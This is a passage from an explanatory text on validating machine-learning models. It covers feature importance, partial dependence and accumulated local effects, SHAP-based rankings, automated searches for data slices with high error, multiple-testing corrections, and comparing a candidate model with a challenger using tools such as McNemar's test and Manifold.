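The explanations revealed a problem with the data. The company had filled in some missing values with placeholders such as 9999, and the model had learned from them. One condition for fraud was that the sickness had lasted less than 50 years, which in practice meant that somebody had recorded its duration. One such rule is enough to show that a model is treating missing data as information.

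### From one case to the whole model

A single case can prove that a fault exists. If a model refuses an applicant but accepts her when only her recorded race changes, its decision about her depended on race, however it treats everyone else. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it shows only one of the changes that would have altered the decision. Getting the same decision after changing her recorded race is better evidence, but only about her, and her address may still give the model some of the same information.

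One case cannot show how common a fault is. A handful of cases chosen because they looked suspicious cannot show this either, since they will probably contain more faults than usual. A random sample avoids this bias but has to be large. A random sample of 20 has a 12% chance of missing a fault that affects 10% of applicants, and an 82% chance of missing one that affects 1%. These chances are higher if the validator does not always recognise the fault on sight.

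Ribeiro and colleagues accept that one explanation is not enough to judge a model. They propose choosing a small set of cases whose explanations together cover the features that matter most across the dataset. This gives a validator more variety for the same effort, but the method covers features that matter to only a few people last. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

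## What can features and groups of features show?

Checks on features use a whole dataset, so they can show how much a model relies on a feature overall, which a handful of cases cannot. Some give a number for how much each feature matters, and others draw a curve that also shows the direction of its effect.

### Shuffling a feature or leaving it out

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs once a feature stops being informative. The validator takes held-out data, shuffles the values in one column and runs the model again. If the column is income, each applicant now has somebody else's income but keeps her own age, debts and outcome. A model that relies on income will make more errors. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, define the importance of feature $j$ as

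$$PI_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}), Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f(X), Y)\bigr]$$

where $L$ measures the error of a prediction, $Y$ is the true outcome, $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the others. Results vary from one shuffle to the next, so it is usual to average over several.

For leave-one-feature-out importance, the validator deletes the column, trains a new model $f_{-j}$ on the remaining ones and compares the errors:

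$$LO_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f_{-j}(X_{-j}), Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f(X), Y)\bigr]$$

Retraining without a feature shows more about the data and the learning algorithm than about the model under validation, because the new model may get the same information from other columns. It also requires the training data, so a bank that has bought a secret model from a vendor cannot do it.

Both measures concern error, but a feature can affect many people without changing the total error. A loan model might use race to refuse some good borrowers and accept the same number of others, without changing its accuracy. Counting how many predictions change after shuffling the feature would reveal this.

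Shuffling also creates impossible cases, as KernelSHAP does when it fills in absent features. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) raises this objection to permutation importance. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes three ways of restricting the shuffle to more realistic values, and reports that they are much better at identifying the features that generated the data. However, some restrictions change what is being measured. If the shuffle preserves the full relationship between income and the other features, the result shows only what income adds to them.

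### Testing features in groups

Suppose a loan model uses both monthly and annual income, which are almost the same thing. Shuffling either one alone lowers accuracy by 0.01, but shuffling both lowers it by 0.12. A validator who tested one feature at a time would conclude that income hardly matters. Each result is correct, but when only one column is shuffled, the model can still get the applicant's income from the other.

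*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* proves that, in linear regression, a feature's permutation importance under squared error is proportional to the square of its weight. If the model splits a weight equally between two identical features, each has half the weight and therefore a quarter of the importance the pair has when shuffled together.

In the scikit-learn documentation example *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a random forest classified breast tumours with about 97% accuracy, yet permutation importance suggested that none of its features mattered. The proposed remedy is to cluster the features by correlation and keep one from each cluster. A random forest retrained on only those features still had an accuracy of 97%.

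A validator who cannot retrain the model can shuffle related features together. For a group $G$, grouped permutation importance is

$$GPI_G = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f(\tilde X_G, X_{-G}), Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f(X), Y)\bigr]$$

Every column in the group gets the same new order, so each applicant receives both the monthly and the annual income of one other person. This preserves the relationships between features in the group but breaks their relationships with features outside it.

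Grouped Shapley importance divides the model's performance among groups of features, much as SHAP divides a prediction among single features. Au and colleagues apply the Shapley formula to whole groups, defining $v(S)$ as the error when all groups are shuffled minus the error when only the groups outside $S$ are shuffled. In the income example, if each column is its own group and the rest of the data stays intact, shuffling either column first raises the error by 0.01, and then shuffling the other raises it by a further 0.11. Averaging over both orders gives each column 0.06, which is a fairer measure of income's importance than 0.01.

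A group's Shapley importance can differ from the sum of its members' values. According to Au and colleagues, this happens when the model has learned combinations of three or more features that span more than one group, and the size of the difference indicates how strong those combinations are.

There are three common ways to choose groups:

- **By meaning.** All the features about payment history might form one group. Software also often turns a category such as occupation into several yes-or-no columns, which belong together because shuffling them separately could give an applicant two occupations or none.
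- **By data source.** Examples are all the measurements from one medical device or all the columns from one credit bureau. This is useful when a single failure could corrupt the whole group.
- **By correlation.** An algorithm clusters features that rise and fall together, as in the tumour example.

Groups chosen by meaning or source can still duplicate each other. Au and colleagues simulated three groups of ten features, in which the second group was a near-copy of the first and the third was unrelated to either. Shuffling each group in turn gave importances of 2.64, 2.57 and 1.75. Leaving out each group in turn and retraining the model gave −0.01, 0.00 and 1.01. The original model relied heavily on both of the first two groups, but a model retrained without one of them performed about as well because the other held nearly the same information.

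They suggest that retraining may be preferable when groups are correlated. That is good advice for someone deciding which data to pay for. But the zeros would mislead a validator who wants to know what the existing model relies on, and shuffling the two copies together is better for that purpose.

### Averaging the profiles

Importance has no direction. A high score for income does not show whether the model treats higher earners as safer or riskier. Partial dependence does, by averaging the ceteris paribus profiles of all $n$ cases:

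$$PD_j(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i \text{ with feature } j \text{ set to } z)$$

To find the curve's height at an income of 30,000, the validator sets everyone's income to 30,000, runs the model and averages the predictions. Repeating this at other incomes gives the rest of the curve. Like shuffling, this can create impossible cases.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) introduced accumulated local effects to avoid this. The method divides a feature's range into short intervals, such as ages 20 to 25. For the people who really are in that interval, it sets their age first to 20 and then to 25, and averages the change in the prediction. It then adds up the average changes from one interval to the next to form a curve. In the limit of very short intervals, as *Interpret-able feedback for AutoML systems* (2021) writes it, the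 curve is

$$ALE_j(z) = \int_{z_{\min}}^{z} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial X_j} \,\middle|\, X_j = t\right] dt - c$$

where the constant $c$ centres the curve vertically. The method is also cheaper. For one feature it runs the model $2n$ times, whereas partial dependence needs $n$ runs for every point on the curve.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* nevertheless lists accumulated local effects among the methods that force a model to extrapolate. In principle this is true, because moving somebody to the edge of an interval can still produce an unrealistic case. But a move from 23 to 25 is a much smaller problem than a move from 60 to 22, so these curves are usually the safer choice when features are correlated.

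### When opposite effects cancel out

If a feature raises the predicted risk for half the cases and lowers it equally for the other half, its partial dependence curve is flat, just as it would be if the model didn't use the feature. Accumulated local effects are also averages and can hide such opposing effects.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* demonstrates this with simulated data in which the outcome rises by 5 for each unit of one feature when another feature is positive, and falls by 5 when it is negative. A model trained on 1,000 such cases had an almost flat partial dependence curve, although the individual profiles clearly sloped up or down. In a milder example from real data, a random forest predicting house prices had a nearly flat partial dependence curve for the age of the homes. The individual profiles suggested that greater age raised the predicted price in areas where homes had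 many rooms, and lowered it elsewhere.

It is good practice to plot the individual profiles behind an average curve, because a feature's opposite effects in different cases can cancel out and leave the average flat. Permutation importance also helps, because such a feature still reduces errors and so scores highly. A feature with high importance and a flat average curve is therefore worth checking for opposite effects.

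Checking by eye which cases have which effect is slow when there are many features and cases. Regional methods automate the search by splitting the data until the effects within each part are similar. REPID, from 2022, grows a separate decision tree of splits for each feature, while GADGET and FD-Trees, both from 2024, use one tree for several features. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods in one framework. Its algorithm compares two explanations that ought to agree, for example each case's own profile and the average profile. It tries possible splits on every feature, keeps the one that most reduces the disagreement, and repeats this within each part. It stops at a set depth or when a part would become too small, then undoes splits that achieved little.

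In a test on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals, the average effect of the hour of day combined rush-hour peaks on working days with an afternoon peak on other days. For a gradient-boosting model, the disagreement between individual and average profiles on test data fell to 30% of its original value after one level of splitting, 12% after two and 4% after three.

The same algorithm can look for parts of the data in which features are nearly uncorrelated, so that shuffling creates fewer impossible cases. In the bicycle data, ordinary permutation importance and a version that accounts for correlations gave nearly the same results after three levels of splitting.

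The method works best when an effect changes abruptly, as between working days and weekends. If the effect changes gradually, the algorithm may need so many parts that nobody can read the result. Memory use grows with the square of the number of cases, so Herbinger and colleagues used samples of 1,000. Because each part contains at least 20 sampled cases, the method will probably miss a pattern that affects one case in a thousand.

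*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses a black-box model to find the regions, then builds a new model that can replace it, with a readable curve for each feature in each region. On 24 datasets, the new model never did worse than a baseline with a single curve per feature. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from these curves than from the heat maps that a rival type of readable model uses for pairs of features. But the new model can only include combinations that the black box has learned.

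### Rankings built from attributions

A popular way to rank features is to calculate SHAP attributions for many cases and average their sizes. The mean absolute Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\bar\phi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_j(x_i)|$$

where $\phi_j(x_i)$ is the feature's attribution for case $i$. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative attributions from cancelling. Unlike permutation importance, the result describes changes in the model's output and not in its errors.

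Ranking features by their average effect can hide one that matters a lot to a few people. If a feature shifts the predicted risk by 0.5 for 1% of applicants and does nothing for the rest, its mean effect is 0.005, so it ranks below a feature that shifts everyone's risk by only 0.01.

In *Summarize with Caution*, a study led from Microsoft and the University of Washington, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) examined how much such rankings depend on the choice of summary. All ten practitioners in their first round of interviews used the mean absolute ranking in their work, although they knew it could mislead. The researchers compared it with rankings by the range of each feature's attributions, by that range after removing the top and bottom 5%, and by how often the feature was among the three most important for a case.

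For a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, capital loss ranked eighth by mean but second by range because of a few extreme values. Capital gain ranked third by mean but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Working hours had a much lower mean than capital gain but were in the top three for 34% of people.

Seven of the ten practitioners then looked at a model, first with the usual ranking and then with all four. Five treated disagreements between the rankings as leads to follow up. One noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible and suggested missing or wrongly entered values. The participants also became less sure that they understood the model, which was probably an improvement, and worried about how long the comparison would take. Everyone saw the usual ranking first, so some of what they noticed later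 may have come from spending more time with the model.

A mean absolute Shapley value of zero does not prove that a model ignores a feature. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model with two features whose actual values all lie on a ring. The model's output depends on both features, but the attribution for one of them is zero at every point on the ring. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that lie off the ring, and the researchers chose the outputs there so that the contributions to that feature's attribution cancel out. An ordinary model is unlikely to do this by accident, but a vendor could design one that does in order to hide its use of a feature.

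Their remedy is to shuffle every column independently before calculating the attributions. They prove that a small average attribution on the shuffled table does mean the feature has little effect, even with the approximate values from KernelSHAP. Shuffling can create impossible cases, which are useful here but cause problems when the aim is to describe how the model treats real people.

### Comparing the model with what experts expect

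Once a validator knows which features matter and in which direction, someone has to judge whether those effects make sense. The easiest expectations to test are monotonic ones, for example that predicted risk should never fall as debt rises. A partial dependence curve can rise even when the profiles of some cases fall, because it averages them. A stricter check is to draw the profile for each case in a large sample and count how many fall anywhere by more than a trivial amount.

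A developer can also retrain the model with the expectation as a constraint and measure how much performance falls. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, did this for five public credit datasets and three software libraries, measuring the percentage fall in AUC. The average fall was 0.1% on a dataset of about a million loans. The highest average was 2.4%, on a dataset of Polish companies in which 41 of the 64 features had constraints. Imposing most sensible expectations about credit therefore seems to reduce AUC only slightly, at least with plenty of data.

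Koklev then deliberately reversed the constraints, using one of the libraries. The average loss in performance rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on one dataset it rose from 0.2% to 21.2%. If a constraint reduces performance about as much as its opposite does, it is worth re-examining. Features such as age are better left unconstrained, because their effect on risk may fall and then rise.

How much worse a model fits under a constraint shows whether an expectation matches the data, which is not always the same as whether it is right. In the pneumonia records, a constraint that asthma must never lower the risk of death would have conflicted with the data, while the dangerous assumption that asthma lowers the risk would have fitted them.

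Experts can also review the top-ranked features. In *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors*, three specialists independently judged the ten leading risk factors for each patient, without knowing which model had produced them. A factor counted as plausible if at least two specialists agreed.

A list of important features can look plausible even when the model is faulty. Most doctors would accept asthma as a relevant factor in pneumonia deaths, and would object only on learning that the model treated it as protective. Reviewers therefore need to see the direction of each effect as well as the feature's name. They should also look further down the list for features that experts expected near the top. Such a feature may rank low because somebody coded it wrongly or because a near-duplicate has taken its place.

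### Who is right when the expert and the model differ?

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted whether doctors would successfully take a child off a ventilator 12 hours later. The model consisted of 46 rules, each describing a group of patients. The researchers asked 25 clinicians whether each group had a better or worse chance of success than the average patient. The clinicians mostly agreed with the model, and their average ratings explained 66% of the variation in the groups' actual success rates.

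The researchers then removed the three rules on which the model and the clinicians differed most. The AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.799 at a second hospital and went from 0.817 to 0.814 at the original hospital, where the difference could be chance. One would expect this if some of the disputed rules reflected peculiarities of the original hospital's data. But the gain is too small to matter much to patients, and the researchers had tried removing different numbers of rules without a separate dataset for choosing among them.

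The most disputed rule covered children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours and were less sedated than most. In the training data, none of them came off the ventilator successfully in the next 12 hours, but the clinicians rated their chances well above average. The success rate was 20% among held-out patients at the same hospital and 40% at the second hospital, so the model's estimate of zero was too low. The clinicians may have been wrong too, as Digitale and colleagues suspect the clinicians read 12 hours as the point when doctors had judged a child ready, rather than the time that had passed so far.

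An expert's objection is therefore a reason to investigate before changing the model. Records from another hospital or lender are better evidence than held-out data from the same source, but only if the other institution works differently. Records from a second hospital that also rushed asthmatics into intensive care would have shown the same asthma pattern.

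## How are cases grouped to find where a model fails?

A model can respond sensibly to each feature on average and still fail for a particular group, such as applicants under 25 with no credit history. One refused applicant does not show that such a group exists, and separate curves for age and credit history do not show how the model performs when both conditions hold. Validators look for these groups by searching for slices of the data with unusually high error, or by grouping cases whose predictions have similar explanations.

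### Searching a table for high error

The simplest search takes one feature at a time, divides its values into ranges and compares the error rates. Torgo, Azevedo and Areosa (2021), in *Beyond Average Performance*, did this for a model that classified 675 breast tumours and made 16 errors. The three most dangerous errors were malignant tumours that the model called benign, and all three tumours had the lowest value of one cell measurement.

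Many faults involve a combination of features, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A table with 20 features of five values each has 100 slices with one condition, 4,750 with two and 142,500 with three. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a program called Slice Finder that searches them in order. It compares the model's average loss on a slice $S$ with its average loss on all the other cases, $S'$. The loss is a penalty for each prediction that grows when the model is confidently wrong. The effect size is

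$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\psi_S - \psi_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

where $\psi$ is the average loss and $\sigma^2$ its variance from case to case. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The search then works as follows:

1. The program turns every feature into categories. It cuts numbers into ranges, such as ages 20 to 30, and puts rare values together as "other".
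2. It forms every slice with one condition and calculates the effect sizes.
3. It takes the slices whose effect size reaches a chosen threshold, largest slice first, and tests whether chance could explain the difference in loss.
4. It reports the slices that pass the test. To each of the others it adds one more condition, and it repeats the process with these smaller slices.
5. It stops when it has found as many slices as the user asked for.

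The test in step 3 is Welch's t-test, which allows for groups of different sizes and variances:

$$t = \frac{\psi_S - \psi_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2/|S| + \sigma_{S'}^2/|S'|}}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of cases in the slice. A tiny slice can have a large effect size but will rarely have a large $t$.

Slice Finder never adds conditions to a slice it has already reported. This saves time and keeps the list short, but it can hide where the model fails worst. For example, once the program has reported married people as a slice, it will not look for a smaller group of married people on whom the model does much worse.

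Married people were the largest slice it reported for a random forest that predicts income from census data, with 14,065 of about 30,000 people and an effect size of 0.58. The next two slices, husbands and wives, total 13,869 people and are probably almost the same people as in the first slice. The last two slices were people with particular capital gains, 94 in one and 67 in the other. These results don't prove that the model has a fault, because the incomes of married people may simply be harder to predict from these features.

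Slice Finder has no minimum slice size, but many other programs do have one. Adding a condition can never make a slice larger, so once a slice is too small, the program can skip every slice inside it. *AutoSlicer* (2022) prunes its search this way. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) measures every group above the minimum size and uses Shapley values to divide a group's deviation from the average among its conditions. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) also prunes by errors and scores, which makes an exact search feasible even for large tables with many features.

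### Images and text

Photographs don't come with columns of data, such as age or income, so one solution is to create some. *HiBug2* (2025) tags each image with attributes, such as an object's color and pose, and then searches combinations of tags. *VISLIX* (2025) describes an earlier tool that detects objects in street scenes, so a slice might be all the images with a bus but no car. For text, *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) uses yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is longer than the median. All of these searches are limited to properties that a person or another model has recorded.

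Another solution uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar images close together. Domino, a widely used method from 2022, groups images that are close together and on which the model makes similar mistakes. Domino then describes each group with the closest match from a list of candidate phrases, as *CASPER* (2026) explains. Nobody has to choose the properties in advance, but *GH-ESD* (2025) objects that the groups are regions in a space of numbers and may not match anything a person would recognise.

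### Grouping cases by their explanations

Searching for cases with high error cannot reveal that a model is right for a bad reason. In the pneumonia records, for example, a model that had learned the asthma pattern would have predicted well for asthmatics. Grouping cases by explanation can reveal such a pattern because it does not depend on the model making mistakes.

*A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) presents a method of this kind, developed with a doctor and a machine-learning expert at NYU Langone Medical Center. The hospital wanted to predict early which emergency patients it would admit, because preparing a bed took about two hours. The team trained a neural network on the medications each patient had received, which were the earliest useful records. The data covered 5,980 patients and 398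 medications, and the network's AUC on test patients was 0.80.

To explain a prediction, the method removes medications from the patient's record one at a time, always choosing the one that changes the predicted score most, until the predicted outcome flips. Suppose a patient has received saline and an antibiotic, and her score is 0.70, above the network's cut-off of 0.53 for predicting admission. If removing the antibiotic lowers the score to 0.40, the antibiotic alone is the explanation. A clean-up step puts back any removed medications that weren't needed to flip the prediction. If the prediction never flips, the whole record counts as the explanation.

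The method then groups all patients with exactly the same explanation. For each group, it shows how many predictions were right and the odds ratio, which is the odds of hospital admission in the group divided by the odds for everyone else. A ratio close to 1 means that the group's medications help little in predicting admission.

The most common explanation was saline, with 313 patients. The hospital had admitted 99 of them, but the network predicted that 93 of those 99 would go home. The odds ratio was about 1.2, which is within the range of chance. This made sense to the doctor, since saline mostly supports other treatment. The network also did poorly on patients who had received a contrast medium, which is taken before a scan. The records included the order for the scan but not its result, so retraining on the same records would not have helped.

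The team therefore collected a larger dataset that included diagnoses. They first trained a network without the diagnoses, and its AUC was only 0.68. They saw from the groups that this was because about half the patients had no medication on record, including more than 11,000 whom the hospital had admitted. The team suspected a recording error. Without these patients, the best AUC returned to 0.80.

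Adding the diagnoses raised the AUC to 0.88, but nearly all the explanations then consisted of diagnoses. Doctors decide on admission at about the time they make the final diagnosis, so the network was mostly reproducing how often each diagnosis led to admission. The team concluded that the model without diagnoses was more useful, despite its lower AUC. A search for high error would have missed the clearest evidence of this problem, such as a group of 115 patients with sepsis, of whom the hospital admitted 114, as the network predicted.

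This is one team's account of its own tool, which handles only yes-or-no features that people can interpret. The tool also relies on cases sharing exactly the same explanation, which is rare when explanations are long or consist of numerical attributions.

*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) groups cases with similar attributions. It treats each case's attributions as a list of numbers, compresses the lists with principal component analysis and clusters them. It then displays the cases on a two-dimensional map, along with the average attributions for each cluster, and the user can merge or split clusters. Compression helps because irrelevant columns can hide the real differences between cases. When the researchers added thousands of noise columns to artificial attributions, clustering became much less accurate without compression but lost little accuracy with it.

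In one use, an expert added meaningless random features to a dataset of 6,600 credit applicants and trained a neural network on it. The random features hardly mattered in clusters with a few strong attributions, but they had relatively larger attributions in clusters with no clear reason for the predictions. The expert therefore advised caution in using the model for unusual applicants. In another use, he removed a cluster with no strong attributions as noise, but a validator should look at those cases first.

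Five other data scientists tried the program. Most were sceptical of the map's layout because they knew about techniques that reduce many dimensions to two. One asked what the space meant and said it "seems quite abstract to me right now". The interviews did not test whether the clusters helped anyone find a real fault.

### A thousand slices and fifty false alarms

Suppose a validator tests a model on 1,000 slices of data, and the model's errors fall at random. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 slices will look faulty by chance. Even with eight independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%.

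The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 1,000 slices would then need a p-value of 0.00005 or less. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it can miss many real faults.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of reported slices that are false. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $r$ for which

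$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share. It then reports the first $r$ slices. With 1,000 slices and $q = 0.10$, reporting 20 of them requires the twentieth-smallest p-value to be 0.002 or less. The guarantee holds on average, if the tests are independent or depend on one another only in certain ways.

Both corrections require the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder instead uses alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for false alarms that each test reduces and each discovery partly restores. But Slice Finder only tests slices whose effect size passes the threshold, so the allowance doesn't reflect the many slices it examined and dropped. This may let through more false alarms than the allowance permits. Repantis and colleagues apply Benjamini–Hochberg to every eligible candidate, however small its effect.

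Another option is to shuffle the errors among the cases and repeat the search many times. Any slice found after shuffling is due to chance, so a real slice should stand out more than the strongest slice in nearly all of the shuffled searches. This method automatically accounts for overlap between slices.

Even a slice where the model really does perform poorly tends to look worse than it is, because the search favors slices where chance raised the measured error. To correct for this, the validator sets aside some cases before searching, then uses them to check only the few slices she found.

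Repantis and colleagues tested 34 properties of questions that a language model had answered. In the data used for searching, one property was associated with a 36-point difference in error rate (p = 0.008). Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment raised the p-value to 0.28, and the difference was only 5 points in fresh data. In simulations with no real patterns, Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment alone left at least one false pattern in about 5–7% of audits. Also requiring a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on fresh data reduced this to about 1.5%.

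However, splitting a small dataset makes real faults harder to find. Repantis and colleagues also simulated audits of their own procedure, which combines shuffling with a check on fresh data, using 55 to 80 cases in each part. The procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. A difference had to be at least 36 points to have an 80% chance of being confirmed. An audit of this size that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound. When a suspicious slice is rare, collecting new cases that fit its description is better than relying on the set-aside data to contain enough of them.

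### Do slice searches find known faults?

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on image datasets with known failing slices, such as landbirds photographed over water. They compared each known slice with the discovered group that matched it best. The first number in each cell below is the share of the group's ten most typical images that belonged to the known slice, and the second is the same share for the whole group. All results are for an ordinary neural network.

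| Known failing slices | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on the wrong background | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Blond men, women in heavy makeup | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.25 / 0.10 |
| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.11 |
| Certain pairs of digits | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.33 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.01 |

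These results are mediocre, and they overstate how well the methods work, because a validator who does not know the answer cannot pick out the best-matching group. The researchers' own method scored 0.78 to 1.00 on the first measure, but it only works on models that predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then base their answer on them.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compared four methods on a benchmark of 886 settings, and Spotlight usually came third, ahead of PlaneSpot. In both papers, the paper's own method came first. According to *HiBug2*, the field has no standard evaluation, and nobody has a complete list of a model's true failing slices.

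A group of images is useful only if someone can say what its members have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to describe where a model was failing, then tested each description on other images that matched it. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. Students were right 35% of the time when they saw randomly chosen errors, 49% when they saw PlaneSpot's groups and 73% when they saw Domino's. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was clearly larger than chance would explain.

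Descriptions that fitted most of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct than other descriptions. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the methods tend to select errors. For example, a group might contain the photographs of giraffes among trees that the model got wrong but leave out the many it got right. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. Automatic descriptions can be wrong too. Konforti and colleagues found that Domino's keywords for a group of misclassified women's faces included "man".

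Less evidence exists on whether people can fix the failures they find. *HiBug2* reports that fixing one slice also improved performance on slices that shared a tag with it. The number of slices on a list is therefore a poor estimate of the number of faults, as with the overlapping slices for married people, husbands and wives in the census data.

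## How are competing models compared?

A competing model can help show whether a slice has many errors because the first model is faulty or because the slice is hard to predict. If another model trained on the same census data predicted married people's incomes well, the data contained the necessary information and the first model failed to use it. If the other model also predicted them poorly, the incomes might be unpredictable from these features, or the two models might share a fault.

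Here, the candidate is the model under validation, and the challenger is the model the validator compares it with. A challenger can be the model already in use, a simpler model that people can read, or a version of the candidate trained with different settings.

### Cases that only one model gets right

Suppose a bank runs both models on the same 1,000 past borrowers and counts who was right:

| | Challenger right | Challenger wrong |
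|---|---|---|
| **Candidate right** | 860 | 30 |
| **Candidate wrong** | 50 | 60 |

The candidate is right about 890 borrowers and the challenger about 910. Both models are right about the same 860 borrowers and wrong about the same 60, so only the other 80, called the discordant cases, can show which model is better.

McNemar's test uses just these. If the models were equally accurate, each discordant case would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the 80 should split roughly 40 to 40. With $b$ cases that only the candidate gets right and $c$ that only the challenger gets right, the test statistic is

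$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here the test statistic is $20^2/80 = 5.0$, which is above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84 and has a p-value of about 0.025. With only a couple of dozen discordant cases, it is better to calculate the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, treating each case as a toss of a fair coin.

Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate groups of borrowers would give a p-value of about 0.14, so ignoring the pairing can hide a real difference. If the discordant cases had split 90 to 110, the two accuracies would be unchanged, but the statistic would be only 2.0.

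McNemar's test assesses which of two models makes more errors, but it doesn't measure how often they disagree. If each model were right about 100 borrowers that the other got wrong, the statistic would be zero, yet the bank would treat a fifth of the borrowers differently depending on which model it chose. A validator should therefore read the discordant cases as well as count them. The 50 that only the challenger gets right are the best place to look for faults in the candidate, while the 30 that only the candidate gets right are cases the bank would get wrong if it switched to the challenger.

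The table requires known outcomes, which a bank lacks for applicants it refused. For those applicants, the validator can see that the models disagree but not which one is right.

### Manifold

The ride-sharing company Uber built Manifold, the comparison tool that Hong and colleagues singled out as an exception. *Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) divides the work into inspection, explanation and refinement. The tool needs only the models' inputs and outputs, so it can compare any types of model that do the same task.

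During inspection, the user looks at overall scores and then narrows the data to a subset worth studying. She may pick cases she knows well, cases that share a feature value, or a symptom set. A symptom set consists of cases with wrong or suspicious predictions, such as those that a new model gets wrong and older ones get right.

Manifold draws a scatterplot for each pair of models and each class to help the user find a symptom set. Each dot is a case, positioned horizontally by one model's prediction and vertically by the other's, so the models disagree on the cases in two of the four quadrants. Dots far from the centre are confident predictions, and colour shows whether the case really belongs to the class. The user can draw a loop around the cases that one model gets right and the other gets confidently wrong.

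During explanation, she compares the features of the symptom set with those of other cases. Manifold measures how much two distributions differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For a single feature, $P(x)$ is the share of the symptom set with the value $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the corresponding share of the comparison group. If the employment field is blank for 60% of the symptom set and 10% of the comparison group, the divergence is 0.75. If the shares were 12% and 10%, it would be 0.002. Sorting features by divergence puts the most distinctive ones first.

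As in a slice search, some differences will be due to chance, and comparing one feature at a time misses combinations. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a distinctive feature may not cause the errors.

Refinement is meant to test the explanation. The user changes the features or the model accordingly, retrains the model and checks whether performance improves. A validator who cannot retrain the model can still change the suspected feature in each case of the symptom set and rerun the model.

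In the first of two case studies, a data scientist had trained 12 models to identify which of three authors wrote an excerpt from a horror story. She compared the two best, a neural network and a much simpler naive Bayes model. Her symptom set consisted of excerpts that the network confidently but wrongly attributed to H. P. Lovecraft and the simpler model classified correctly. Most were by Edgar Allan Poe. The most common word in them was "old", which Lovecraft also used a lot. She concluded that removing the word or reducing its weight might help, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that anyone tried. Deleting "old" from those excerpts and rerunning the network would have been a quick test.

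The second case study did reach refinement. The task was to predict hourly bicycle rentals, and the user selected the hours when the two best models both predicted too many rentals and the hours when both predicted too few. These two groups differed most in hour of day, temperature and wind speed. She built new features from these differences and trained another model, which reduced the error score from 0.357 to 0.341. She started from errors that the models shared, so comparing models can be useful even where they agree.

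Ten practitioners at the company gave feedback on Manifold. They had previously examined each model separately and then tried to combine the results, which was tedious even with four or five models. One liked being able to "use different models as different lenses to examine data". Two found the plots confusing at first. The evidence is weak, because these people had been involved in the project and nobody measured whether Manifold helped them find more faults in their models.

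### Boxer and more specific questions

Some faults appear only when a validator combines several conditions, such as by selecting the cases in a particular group that one model gets right and another gets wrong. *Boxer* (Gleicher, Barve and colleagues, 2020) presents a program for building such subsets. Each bar of a chart stands for a set of cases. The user selects two sets at a time and can take their overlap, union or difference, while every other chart shows where the selected cases fall.

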